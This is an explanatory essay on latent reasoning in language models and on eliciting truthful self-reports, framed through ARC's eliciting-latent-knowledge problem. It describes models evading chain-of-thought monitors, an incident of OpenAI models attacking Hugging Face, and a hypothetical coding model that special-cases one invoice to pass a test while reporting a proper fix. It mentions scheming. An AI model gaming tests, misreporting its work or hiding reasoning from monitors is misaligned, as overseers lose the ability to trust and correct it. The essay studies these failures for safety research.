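# Self-report of latent reasoning as a case of the eliciting-latent-knowledge problem

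## Latent reasoning and the eliciting-latent-knowledge problem

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model does in its hidden vectors, without writing it out as text. People can't read those vectors directly, so they need another way to learn how the model reached an answer. One proposal is to get a report in words, either from the model itself or from a decoder trained on its internal states.

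The eliciting-latent-knowledge problem (ELK) covers reports of this kind, although it was originally posed about facts about the world. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, set it out in December 2021. Suppose a model represents some fact that humans cannot check. Developers can train it to answer questions by marking its answers right or wrong, but only on questions whose answers they already know. On those questions, a model that has learned to give the answer its markers expect earns the same marks as a model that has learned to report what it represents. The two models can give different answers to other questions, and developers cannot tell from the marks which one they have trained.

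### Written reasoning and latent thoughts

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer turns each token into a vector called an embedding and passes it through a stack of layers. The top layer outputs the last hidden state, hₜ, for position t in the text. The model multiplies hₜ by a matrix W and applies the softmax function, which turns the resulting scores into probabilities over the vocabulary. It then samples one token and feeds that token's embedding into the first layer at the next position.

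The stack has a fixed number of layers, so one pass can take a computation only so far. A chain of thought, meaning reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, gets round this limit. The model writes down an intermediate result, the text goes back in at the bottom, and the next pass starts from there. The text is mostly in ordinary language, so people and automated monitors can follow it. It is also a narrow channel. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, put a token at about 15 bits of information and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at about 40,960 bits, some 2,700 times as much. (That is a figure for capacity. How much of the room a trained model uses is another matter.)

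Latent reasoning skips the token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a design called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which changes a single step of the procedure:

- Written step: next input = e(xₜ₊₁), the embedding of a token xₜ₊₁ sampled from softmax(Whₜ)
- Latent step: next input = hₜ

If a latent stretch begins after position i, the model's inputs up to position t are e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, hₜ₋₁. Each fed-back vector is a latent thought. Special markers open and close the stretch, and afterwards the model returns to ordinary text. Hao and colleagues leave the next-token probabilities undefined inside the stretch because they do not intend a latent thought to map back to language. They still compute softmax(Whₜ) there as a probe, to see which words score highest.

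Training begins with ordinary written solutions. At stage k, Hao and colleagues replace the first k written steps with latent thoughts and score the model only on the remaining text. They stress that this objective does not train a latent thought to compress the step it replaced, only to help predict what comes after. A latent thought may therefore hold something quite different from that step. Their analysis suggests this happens on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver has to find a path through a graph of statements. They interpret the latent thoughts of a small model (GPT-2) as holding several possible next steps at once, much as a breadth-first search does. If they are right, no single line of a written solution describes such a state.

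*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the feedback loop but changes the training. The same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher works through a written solution before answering, while the student produces six latent thoughts before answering. A small network transforms each hidden state before it goes back in, so the next input is a function of hₜ rather than hₜ itself. Training pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at only one token, the colon in "The answer is:". On GSM8k, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, the GPT-2 version scores 43.7%, compared with 44.1% for the same model trained to write its reasoning and 19.1% for one trained to answer directly. For a Llama model of about a billion parameters, the corresponding scores are 55.6%, 61.6% and 30.9%.

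Those gaps suggest that the latent thoughts contribute a good deal to the answers. But CODI, like Coconut, gives the individual latent thoughts no target to imitate. It enforces a resemblance to written reasoning only at the end of the latent stretch. Shen and colleagues also had to remove the last written step from the training solutions, because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from that step and leave the rest of the reasoning out of the state the student was supposed to match. Both designs are still small in scale. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares the two, and the largest model it tests has four billion parameters.

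### Recurrent depth and the reports about GPT-6 Astra

A recurrent-depth model, also known as a looped transformer, sends a vector back through some of its own layers at the same position before it produces a token, whereas Coconut sends the vector at the top of the stack on to the next position. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Its first group of layers, the prelude, turns the text into a vector e. A core block R then repeatedly updates a state, sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), starting from random numbers. A final group, the coda, turns the last state into next-token probabilities. The model has eight layers, four of them in the core, so running the core 32 times gives 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of processing. The operator can raise the number of rounds when the model runs, and more rounds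 improve its results on reasoning benchmarks. However, *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that every round adds delay and that memory use also grows with the number of rounds in standard implementations. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it does more computing between one token and the next.

This became a public controversy on 1 September 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. The article reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released two days later. Hashim (2026) writes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the claim came from one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. "Neuralese" is the informal name for reasoning in vectors that humans cannot read.

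OpenAI did not fully confirm the report. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote on X that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised to give details of the architecture later. Neither of OpenAI's posts from launch week mentions recurrent depth. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes additional monitoring of the chain of thought, and *Safety overview* (2026) covers the results of safety tests. A week after the first report, Raschka (2026) still treated the architecture as a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. By October, Understanding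 AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* treated it as settled that OpenAI had made a change allowing longer computation before each token.

OpenAI does confirm that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The safety overview reports that Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there, but it does not connect this with the architecture. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the models becoming more capable, not to "architecture changes". No public evidence links the decline to Astra's recurrence, which has been reported and all but conceded.

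Some researchers were still very alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". In a post that appears in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said he did not know whether Astra itself was much harder to monitor. He worried that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence until monitors could learn nothing from the written reasoning. Several experts told Kahn much the same, and they feared the precedent more than the model. Kahn cites studies in which looped models match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so competitors have a reason to copy the technique and take it further.

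A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the fullest account of the calmer reading. If a four-layer model sends data through layers 2 and 3 three times (1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4), it does eight layers of processing. The post argues that this is no worse for monitoring than an ordinary eight-layer model, and that companies have been adding layers for years without objection. Monitoring depends on how much computation the model can do between one written token and the next. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing and the model gets 100 before it has to write something down, the plan leaves traces in the tokens written along the way. This would not hold for a model that looped without limit and never wrote anything, but the post doubts that anyone can train one at present, since today's models learned to reason largely from human text.

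This seems to describe Astra correctly if Pachocki's figure is right. Outsiders can't check the figure, because OpenAI never published the depth of GPT-4 either. The argument is much weaker as a reply to Shlegeris, whose point is about the next model. Adding real layers means building a bigger network, while adding rounds in a design like the one Geiping and colleagues built only means changing a number and waiting longer for the output. There is little doubt that models are getting better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring, whatever the cause. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's own finding that the successor model does this better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

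### A report in place of the text

Developers lose a way to investigate incidents when models stop reasoning in readable text. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour "from a model's reasoning and actions". Without legible reasoning, monitors have only the model's actions to go on, and by then it may be too late to prevent harm.

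The obvious substitute is to ask. Whatever the model worked out in its latent steps must be present in its hidden states in some form, or the final answer could not depend on it. Language models are also very good at producing explanations on request. Call the model whose reasoning is in question the reasoner, and call whatever answers questions about its states the reporter. A reporter can take three forms:

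- **The reasoner itself.** It completes its latent steps, and then somebody asks it in ordinary text what it did.
- **An added output head.** Developers attach a second set of output layers to the reasoner. These read the same internal states that produce the answer, but their output is a description of the reasoning.
- **A separate decoder.** Another model receives a copy of the hidden states as its input and answers questions about them.

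All of these need to be trained, or at least checked, against descriptions that somebody believes to be correct. They can tell us much more than the word-scoring probe in Coconut, which returns a handful of likely tokens for a vector, because a reporter returns sentences and can answer follow-up questions. But sentences can also mislead more easily. A reporter built from a language model will produce a fluent, sensible account of how one might solve a problem whether or not that account has anything to do with the states it was given.

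Hao and colleagues note that earlier studies found models whose written reasoning differed from the reasoning they used. Still, a chain of thought is at least an input to the steps that come after it. A report produced after the answer cannot affect that answer, so a false report doesn't lower the reasoner's performance, and ordinary training for correct answers exerts no pressure to make the report true. Any such pressure has to come from the labels used to train the reporter, and ELK concerns how far those labels can make its reports true.

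### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with a story about a diamond kept in a building called the SmartVault. The building has a great many sensors and actuators, and an AI system operates them because they are too complicated for people to operate. The system's central part is a predictor, a learned model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People watch predicted videos and judge how good each outcome looks. Developers train another model to imitate those judgements, and the system then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

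This procedure selects actions by how the predicted video looks, not by whether the diamond is safe. Some action sequence might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted video would look excellent, so the search would select that sequence. More cameras would help for a time, and Christiano and colleagues don't object to adding them. But they don't want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan could defeat any fixed set of sensors, and partly because it seems dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from one's own security system.

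Their alternative is to use information the predictor already has. To forecast correctly what a camera will show after somebody tampers with it, the predictor has to account for the tampering. It therefore contains the information that the picture is false, even though this never appears in the video. This is the "latent knowledge" of the title. People also understand what it means for a camera to show something other than what is in the room. If they could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer that drew on the predictor's information, they could reject the bad plan without understanding how it worked.

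So Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output head that shares all the predictor's computation about what is happening but outputs answers to questions instead of video. Nobody can supply reliable answers for the hard cases, but developers can let a weak AI whose actions people can follow from beginning to end run the vault, and have people label what happened. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, as long as anyone would notice. The developers train the reporter on these labeled cases and hope that what it learns carries over to the hard ones.

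ARC saw some reason for this hope. The predictor has already learned a model of the situation, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer a question about it may well be to put that model into words. But another reporter also passes the same training.

### How two reporters compute an answer

To describe both reporters exactly, Christiano and colleagues assume that the world is represented as a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram whose nodes are variables, with an arrow from one node to another wherever the second depends on the first. Each node has probabilities for its possible values given the values of the nodes that point to it. Inference consists of fixing the observed nodes at their values and computing the probabilities of the possible values of all the others.

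The predictor has such a net. It fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and the action sequence, then works out the probabilities of the rest, including the second part of the video, which it outputs. Some of its other nodes may be quite low-level, such as the voltage on a particular wire. The people who label the data have their own net, with nodes for things people think about, such as where the diamond is. They see both parts of the video and the actions, infer the values of their other nodes, and read off the answer to the question.

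The direct translator answers like this:

1. It takes the values that the predictor has inferred for its nodes, including the nodes that never show up on camera.
2. It applies a function that converts those values into values for the human's nodes. In ARC's example the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is at that point, and the human has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The function goes through the points, finds the diamond, and checks which of the human's options covers that spot.
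3. It reads the answer off the human's nodes, just as the human would.

The human simulator goes a different way:

1. It takes only three things from the predictor: the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted second part of the video.
2. It runs the human's own inference on them, and so works out what a person would conclude after seeing that footage.
3. It reads the answer off the human's nodes.

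The translator and the simulator share the same last step but fill in the human's nodes differently. The translator uses what the person ought to believe, given everything the predictor has inferred, while the simulator uses what the person would believe based on the footage.

In symbols, let z stand for all the values the predictor has inferred and T for the translation into human terms. Let H be human inference from footage and actions, let v₁ and v₂ be the two parts of the video and a the actions, and let A be the step that reads an answer off the human's nodes. Then:

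- Human label: A(H(v₁, a, v₂))
- Direct translator: A(T(z))
- Human simulator: A(H(v₁, a, predicted v₂))

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers depart from the labels. The simulator's formula is the formula that generated the labels, so as long as the predicted video matches the real one, its loss is zero on every example. The translator's loss is zero wherever the human's conclusion agrees with the predictor's information, and the developers chose the training cases to make sure that it does. For the question of whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, the cases look like this:

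| Situation | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI in control, diamond safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak AI in control, diamond stolen, camera tampering obvious | No | No | No |
| Strong AI in control, diamond stolen, tampering undetectable | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) |

The training data contain cases like the first two rows and none like the third, where nobody could supply a correct label. The two reporters give identical answers on the training data, so their loss is identical and does not favour either one. If training produced the simulator, the search would again favour plans that make the camera image misleading, because the simulator answers as people would, and people would be fooled by the image.

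Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse by favouring the simulator. If a labeller gets even one training case wrong, the simulator keeps its perfect score by reproducing the error, while the translator is penalised for giving the true answer. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume flawless labels, which strengthens their argument because the ambiguity between the two remains even then.

ARC accepts that real neural networks will be messier than a predictor that reasons by inference in a tidy Bayes net, with heuristics and several kinds of reasoning mixed together. It still uses the Bayes net predictor as a test because it judges training methods by the worst case. It treats research as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for any possible situation where the method would fail. A Bayes net predictor is possible, so a method that fails on it has failed,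 however unlikely such a predictor may be. ARC also thinks messy systems probably do something similar at least part of the time, and it sees no reason why messiness would make honest reporting easier.

This argument does not show that training will produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent (the standard procedure for adjusting a network to reduce its loss) would find. The translator may be simpler to learn, at least when T is as easy as looking up where the diamond is, but it may be far harder if the machine's concepts have no simple counterpart among human ones. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement, describes learning to map an AI's model of the world to a human's as the core difficulty.

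## Translating the reasoning or simulating what humans expect

The SmartVault argument carries over to latent reasoning once the steps of the reasoning take the place of the diamond. The parts correspond like this:

| ELK as ARC posed it | ELK for latent reasoning |
|---|---|
| Predictor | Reasoner |
| First part of the video, and the actions | Prompt |
| Predicted second part of the video | Final answer |
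| Where the diamond is | Which steps the reasoner took |
| "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" | "How did you get that answer?" |
| People's judgements of what happened | Written solutions |
| Runs by a weak AI that people can follow | Known-answer cases, where developers believe they know what the reasoner did |
| A theft that leaves the picture unchanged | An unexpected method that leaves the answer unchanged |

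Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, built something very close to what the right-hand column describes. Their model produces latent thoughts in the same way as Coconut and then answers the question. The same model then receives its own latent thoughts, without the question, and an instruction to write out the reasoning they encode.

Write x for the question, s for the latent thoughts, y for the correct answer, c for a written solution and d for the instruction. In the basic version, training reduces the sum of two losses:

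- Answer loss: −log p(y | x, s), averaged over the tokens of the answer
- Report loss: −log p(c | d, s), averaged over the tokens of the solution

The label c is a reference trace, a written solution that stands in for a description of the latent steps. It comes from the dataset and isn't based on what this model did. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that latent thoughts have no human-readable ground truth to use instead. ARC's labellers had slightly better evidence because they watched footage of the events they described.

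### Where the mapping holds and where it strains

The central argument about eliciting latent knowledge applies unchanged to self-reports of latent reasoning. It depends on a procedure that generates labels that are correct in some cases and incorrect in others. The loss does not depend on whether the labels describe diamonds or arithmetic.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the argument in this general form. They define an "evaluation simulator" as an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator takes to be true, and note that the evaluator need not be human. A file of reference traces could serve as the evaluator. They then consider an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that all perform optimally in training, it may produce the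 evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

Their proof covers questions about the value of a variable, such as whether a piece of code is correct. "Which of these methods did the reasoner use?" is such a question if someone can list the methods in advance. They leave questions about causal structure to later work, and asking how an answer came about is partly a question about causal structure. They also assume that the developers and the AI share a set of variables, so their result doesn't depend on an ontology mismatch, the lack of a simple correspondence between a model's concepts and human ones.

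The mapping is looser elsewhere, because Christiano and colleagues confine themselves to straightforward facts about the outside world and deliberately avoid questions about what an AI is "trying" to do, whereas the steps of a computation are inside the AI. But one of their examples is very close to the present problem. Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and Bob replies "Paris". Normally he says this because he remembers it. Suppose, though, that somebody has replaced that part of his brain with a tiny machine that works out the answer and makes him say it. They hold that it would then be unambiguously wrong to explain his reply by saying "because he learned the answer in school". Bob's answer is still correct, so the error is entirely in the account of how he reached it.

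They are more lenient where people have no account of the mechanism. If Bob picks 7 as a random number, they accept "randomness" as the explanation even if tiny machines nudged his neurons towards 7. By the same standard, a reporter doesn't have to explain every number in a hidden state, but it must correctly report the steps that people have words for, such as "divided by 4".

A model may also perform an operation without representing that it did. The predictor has to represent the theft to make its forecast, but a reasoner that divides 48 by 4 has to represent the result, 12, and perhaps not the division. A translator may then have to infer the operation from the values before and after it, which is harder than looking up where a diamond is.

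The mapping also assumes that the latent thoughts contain the reasoning. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers removed or disturbed latent thoughts and the models' predictions mostly stayed the same. In such models, the answer may depend largely on computation elsewhere, for instance in the layers that process the question. Even a perfect translation of the latent thoughts would then leave out most of the computation behind the answer.

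Recovering a sensible solution from the latent states doesn't show that the model used it to reach its answer. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) tests separately whether latent thoughts decode into the expected intermediate results and whether the answer follows from those decoded results. Its model's latent thoughts contain every reference result in the right order on about half of the questions. Testing the two separately is especially relevant to a design like Zhao and colleagues', where the report loss shapes the latent thoughts themselves. Training might lead the model to reason as the reference traces describe, which would make the reports true, or to store a textbook solution in its latent thoughts and compute the answer some other way.

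### Fitting the labels without reading the steps

A shortcut reporter is any reporter that fits its training labels without reading the reasoning steps. Call the answer that the reasoner prints ŷ. The direct translator computes T(s), a conversion of the latent thoughts into human terms. Latent reasoning leaves room for at least these alternatives:

- **Human simulator:** E(x, ŷ). It looks at the question and the printed answer, and writes the solution that a reader would expect to lie behind them.
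- **Re-solver:** M(x). It looks at the question, solves it again by a standard method, and presents its own working as the reasoner's.
- **Answer reader:** G(x, r(s)). It extracts the final answer from the states (that is the function r) and makes up steps that lead there.

The human simulator is ARC's reporter applied to a new setting. The re-solver most closely resembles a reporter in ARC's discussion of a possible fix. In that fix, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the labels. The operator knows which trick they used, so a reporter that copies the watchers' conclusions will get some labels wrong. But Christiano and colleagues describe another bad reporter that matches the labels as well as the direct translator does. It uses human concepts as well as it possibly can, checking for every one of, say, a hundred software vulnerabilities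 that a person might have exploited. It goes wrong only later, if the AI exploits something that human concepts leave out altogether.

A re-solver can be similarly competent. It may solve problems that its labellers find difficult, and its working may be free of errors. Improving its performance on the task makes its reports more convincing but no more accurate about what the reasoner did.

The answer reader is probably the easiest to mistake for a translator, because its reports depend on the states. A developer who replaced the states with noise would see the reports get much worse, and might conclude that the reporter had been reading the reasoning. iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* give a crude example, a decoder trained on the latent thoughts of a small CODI model. When asked what the model was thinking about, the decoder replied "72", the final answer to the problem.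 The notes suggest this happened because all the training tasks had involved the final answer.

Changing one input at a time separates some of these reporters. For example, suppose a separate decoder has access to the question, the printed answer and the latent thoughts for 47 × 25 = 1175. If the printed answer is changed to 1150, the human simulator will try to account for 1150, but the other reporters' output won't change. If the latent thoughts are instead replaced with those from 46 × 25 = 1150, the answer reader and the direct translator will both describe a route to 1150, but the output of the human simulator and the re-solver won't change. Distinguishing the answer reader from the translator requires a problem where two different routes lead to the same answer.

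### Multiplying by 25

Imagine a reasoner that multiplies whole numbers by 25 in its latent thoughts. For most numbers it splits off the tens from the units. For multiples of 4 it takes a shortcut of its own, which works because 25 is a quarter of 100:

- If n is not a multiple of 4, write n = 10a + b. Then 25n = 250a + 25b.
- If n is a multiple of 4, 25n = (n ÷ 4) × 100.

It computes 47 × 25 as 1000 + 175 = 1175, and 48 × 25 as 12 × 100 = 1200. Both methods always give the correct answer.

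The developers know about the splitting but not the exception. They train a reporter on 1,000 numbers, none of them a multiple of 4 (for instance, the odd numbers from 1 to 1,999). For 47, the label is "40 × 25 = 1000, 7 × 25 = 175, 1000 + 175 = 1175". The reasoner makes no mistakes on these numbers, so every label accurately describes what it did.

For 47 × 25, the direct translator finds 1000 and 175 in the latent thoughts, identifies them as the two partial products, and writes down the steps. The human simulator takes "47 × 25" and "1175" and writes the solution a reader would expect, which splits 47. The re-solver works out the problem again by splitting 47 itself. The answer reader finds 1175 in the states and writes a split that adds up to it. All four produce the same words, both here and on the other 999 cases, so they all have zero loss, and adding another million odd numbers would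 not change that.

Then someone asks about 48 × 25.

| | 47 × 25 (like the training cases) | 48 × 25 (unlike them) |
|---|---|---|
| What the reasoner does | 1000 + 175 | 12 × 100 |
| What the developers expect | 1000 + 175 | 1000 + 200 |
| Direct translator | 1000 + 175 | 12 × 100 |
| Human simulator | 1000 + 175 | 1000 + 200 |
| Re-solver | 1000 + 175 | 1000 + 200 |
| Answer reader | 1000 + 175 | 1000 + 200 |
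| Final answer | 1175 | 1200 |

The two reports for 48 give different steps but the same answer, 1200. That answer is correct, so checking it doesn't show which reporter the developers have trained. Checking the steps doesn't help either, because 40 × 25 is 1000, 8 × 25 is 200, and they add up to 1200. Every line of the shortcut report is true of the numbers, and the report is false only as a description of how the reasoner got the answer. Someone who marked the reports like homework would have to give both full marks, and might even prefer the false one because it looks like all the others.

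Hiding the question from the reporter, as Zhao and colleagues do, wouldn't rule out the shortcuts in this example. An answer reader that finds 1200 in the states can divide by 25, recover the 48, and write out the usual split. A re-solver might also find the question in the latent thoughts, because their training rewards the model for putting all the context the written solution needs into those thoughts.

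This example makes the problem look easier to fix than it is. If the developers had picked their 1,000 numbers at random, about 250 would have been multiples of 4. The chance of getting none is (3/4)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹²⁵, so a gap like this needs a cause, such as the decision to use only odd numbers. Anyone who suspected an exception for multiples of 4 could test for it. But the developers of a real reasoner don't know what its exceptions depend on. Covering the right cases also helps only if their labels are correct.

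Which method the reasoner used matters even though both work, because an account of the method also shows where the reasoner might fail. Suppose it occasionally treats 50 as a multiple of 4, divides, drops the remainder and answers 1200 instead of 1250. Someone who had read the translator's report on 48 would know that the division step could go wrong, but the report with the split doesn't mention division.

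Real models can use stranger methods than dividing by 4. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, without writing anything out, by combining two paths: one estimates the sum and the other works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they argue that the models add by manipulating this helix.

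A textbook account isn't always wrong, however. The small model in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) learned multiplication from suitably formatted data and represents the carry explicitly, so a report that mentioned carrying would have some basis in that model, though none in Anthropic's account of Claude. The paper also cites earlier findings that large pretrained models do arithmetic with heuristics tied to particular ranges of inputs, which makes an exception for multiples of 4 seem less far-fetched. None of these models was using latent thoughts in Coconut's sense, so they show only that a network's internal method can either match or differ from the one people would write down.

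### A repair that only satisfies the test

A coding model can cause damage with the same kind of false report. Suppose a company's program for totaling invoices rounds each line down to a whole cent before adding, so its totals are often too low. One automated test fails because an invoice that should total $104.37 comes out at $104.36. The correct fix is to add the unrounded lines and round once at the end.

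The company gives the job to a model that reasons in latent thoughts, where it works out that the test uses only this one invoice. It writes a patch of several hundred lines that rearranges the rounding code without changing its effect, and adds an entry to a long table of account adjustments. The entry adds one cent whenever the program processes that invoice number. The test passes, but the program still gets all the other affected invoices wrong.

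Somebody then asks how the model fixed the bug. A direct translator reports that the model recognised the invoice from the test and made an exception for it. The shortcut reporters each give a more reassuring account, for different reasons. The human simulator says the model corrected the rounding, because a reviewer would conclude that from skimming the patch and seeing the test pass. The re-solver works out how to repair the program and describes that repair. The answer reader finds the finished patch in the model's states and makes up an ordinary explanation of how the model reached it. If the developers trained the reporter on small repairs that they could follow from beginning to end, where the model really had fixed the bug, then labels like "corrected the rounding" were always true in training.

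Like the SmartVault story, and unlike the multiplication example, this case involves tampering. In the multiplication example, dividing by 4 gives the right answer for every number the reasoner uses it on. Here, the exception for one invoice only makes the test pass, so the test is like a camera that somebody has tampered with. In a similar example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct, and then has to judge code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

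Unlike with 48 × 25, the company could catch the problem here without any report. The special case is in the patch, so a reviewer could find it by reading every line or trying a few more invoices. Such a review may well be the better safeguard when the output is short enough to read. It won't help when the reasoning leaves no trace in the output, and it becomes impractical when a model writes more code than anyone has time to review.

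### Why a false report need not be a lie

The reporter did not lie about the invoice. A lie requires the speaker to believe one thing and assert another, and none of the shortcut reporters works out the true steps and then withholds them. E(x, ŷ) and M(x) don't contain s at all, and the answer reader's G(x, r(s)) takes only the final answer from s. Gradient descent adjusted the reporter until its output matched the labels, which described ordinary repairs, and the reporter carries out the same computation on a new case.

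Friedl and colleagues distinguish a truthful answer, which matches the facts, from an honest one, which is the answer the agent's own beliefs make most probable. "1000 + 200" is not a truthful account of how the reasoner handled 48. It is dishonest in their sense only if the reporter has beliefs about the reasoner's steps that make a different account more probable. A separate decoder that never extracts those steps may have no such beliefs.

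A model that uses one method and describes another may not be lying, though the word "lie" seems more natural when a model reports on itself, since the same network does both. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic directly. If so, the two abilities developed from different material, and there was little pressure for them to match. Claude would then be a human simulator when it explains its sums, with no motive to conceal anything.

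Separate decoders also fail in ways that don't look like deceit. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that they hallucinate and give vague answers. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes one that answered more readily when it received no internal states.

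The reasoner in the invoice case might have learned to special-case tests because its training rewarded passing them. It might even be scheming, meaning that it pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. The reporter can hide those aims without sharing or representing them. If it learned from ordinary solutions to give ordinary accounts, it will also give an ordinary account of a scheming reasoner's work, without any coordination between the two. A developer could search the reporter for deceptive intent and correctly find none, even though its report is false.

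## What training on cases with known answers can and cannot establish

A reporter learns from its labels, so it matters what developers know when they write them. They can use written solutions, which the reasoner has usually already trained on. They can also train a model to reason in a way they chose beforehand, or interfere with a latent thought and record the effect on the answer. Each method gives them some true information about the reasoner, but none gives them a full description of its steps, and a shortcut reporter can fit the labels in every case.

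### Written solutions as labels

Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. This does not establish that the latent thoughts for a problem hold its solution in compressed form, so the solution may be the wrong label for them.

The developers know only that the solution is correct and that the model trained on it, though they can also check that the model gets the same answer. But many problems have more than one correct solution. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tested latent reasoning models on a version of GSM8k with up to ten valid solutions per problem and a median of five. The dataset doesn't show which of these solutions a model used, if any.

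When the label is a reference trace, a re-solver or a human simulator can reproduce it without using the latent thoughts, so both get full marks whether or not the trace describes what the latent thoughts do. The direct translator gets full marks only when the trace describes them correctly, so its score depends on how often the reasoner follows the trace.

### Arithmetic: the intermediate results are often there

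Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and of a Llama model with about a billion parameters, each with six latent thoughts. They scored every token in the vocabulary against each latent thought and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. They then searched backwards from the final answer, checking that the numbers needed for each step appeared earlier than that step's result.

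In one of their problems, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The reference trace is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, the top-scoring token is 30 at an early latent position, 40 at a later one and 70 after that.

In the headline result, the search may take operands from the question, and it finds a complete reference trace in 93% of correctly answered problems for the GPT-2 Coconut model and 65% to 71% for the other three models. If every operand has to appear in the latent thoughts, the success rate drops to 65% for GPT-2 Coconut and 8% to 17% for the others.

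Allowing numbers from the question seems fair, because a transformer can attend to the question during every latent step. But the search then mostly checks for intermediate results. For Carmen's problem, it only requires 30 and 40 to appear before 70. It also ignores operators, because the latent thoughts rarely encode them in a form this method can read. For 48 × 25, the search could show that 12 appeared during the computation, but not that the model got it by dividing.

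Chance doesn't explain these results. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five random traces taken from other problems of the same length, they found at least one of them only 2% to 8% of the time. They also ran a harder test on 460 problems, in which the search wasn't given a known solution. They guessed which step a latent thought encoded, changed one number in the question, and checked whether the decoded result changed as it should if the guess was right. For the GPT-2 Coconut model, they could verify a whole trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The Llama version of Coconut did up to 49 percentage points worse.

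This second test is better evidence about which operations the model performs. If the decoded number goes from 30 to 40 when Carmen solves a fourth crossword, the model has probably multiplied. The test doesn't show whether the final answer depends on that number, since a model could compute 30 in its latent thoughts and reach 70 some other way.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They trained a control model on Coconut's schedule but without the feedback loop, so that it had fixed, learned tokens where Coconut has latent thoughts. The states at those positions decoded into correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. Yet the control needed them much less, as the accuracy figures (in per cent) show for GPT-2 models with and without their thoughts:

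| Model | Graph puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
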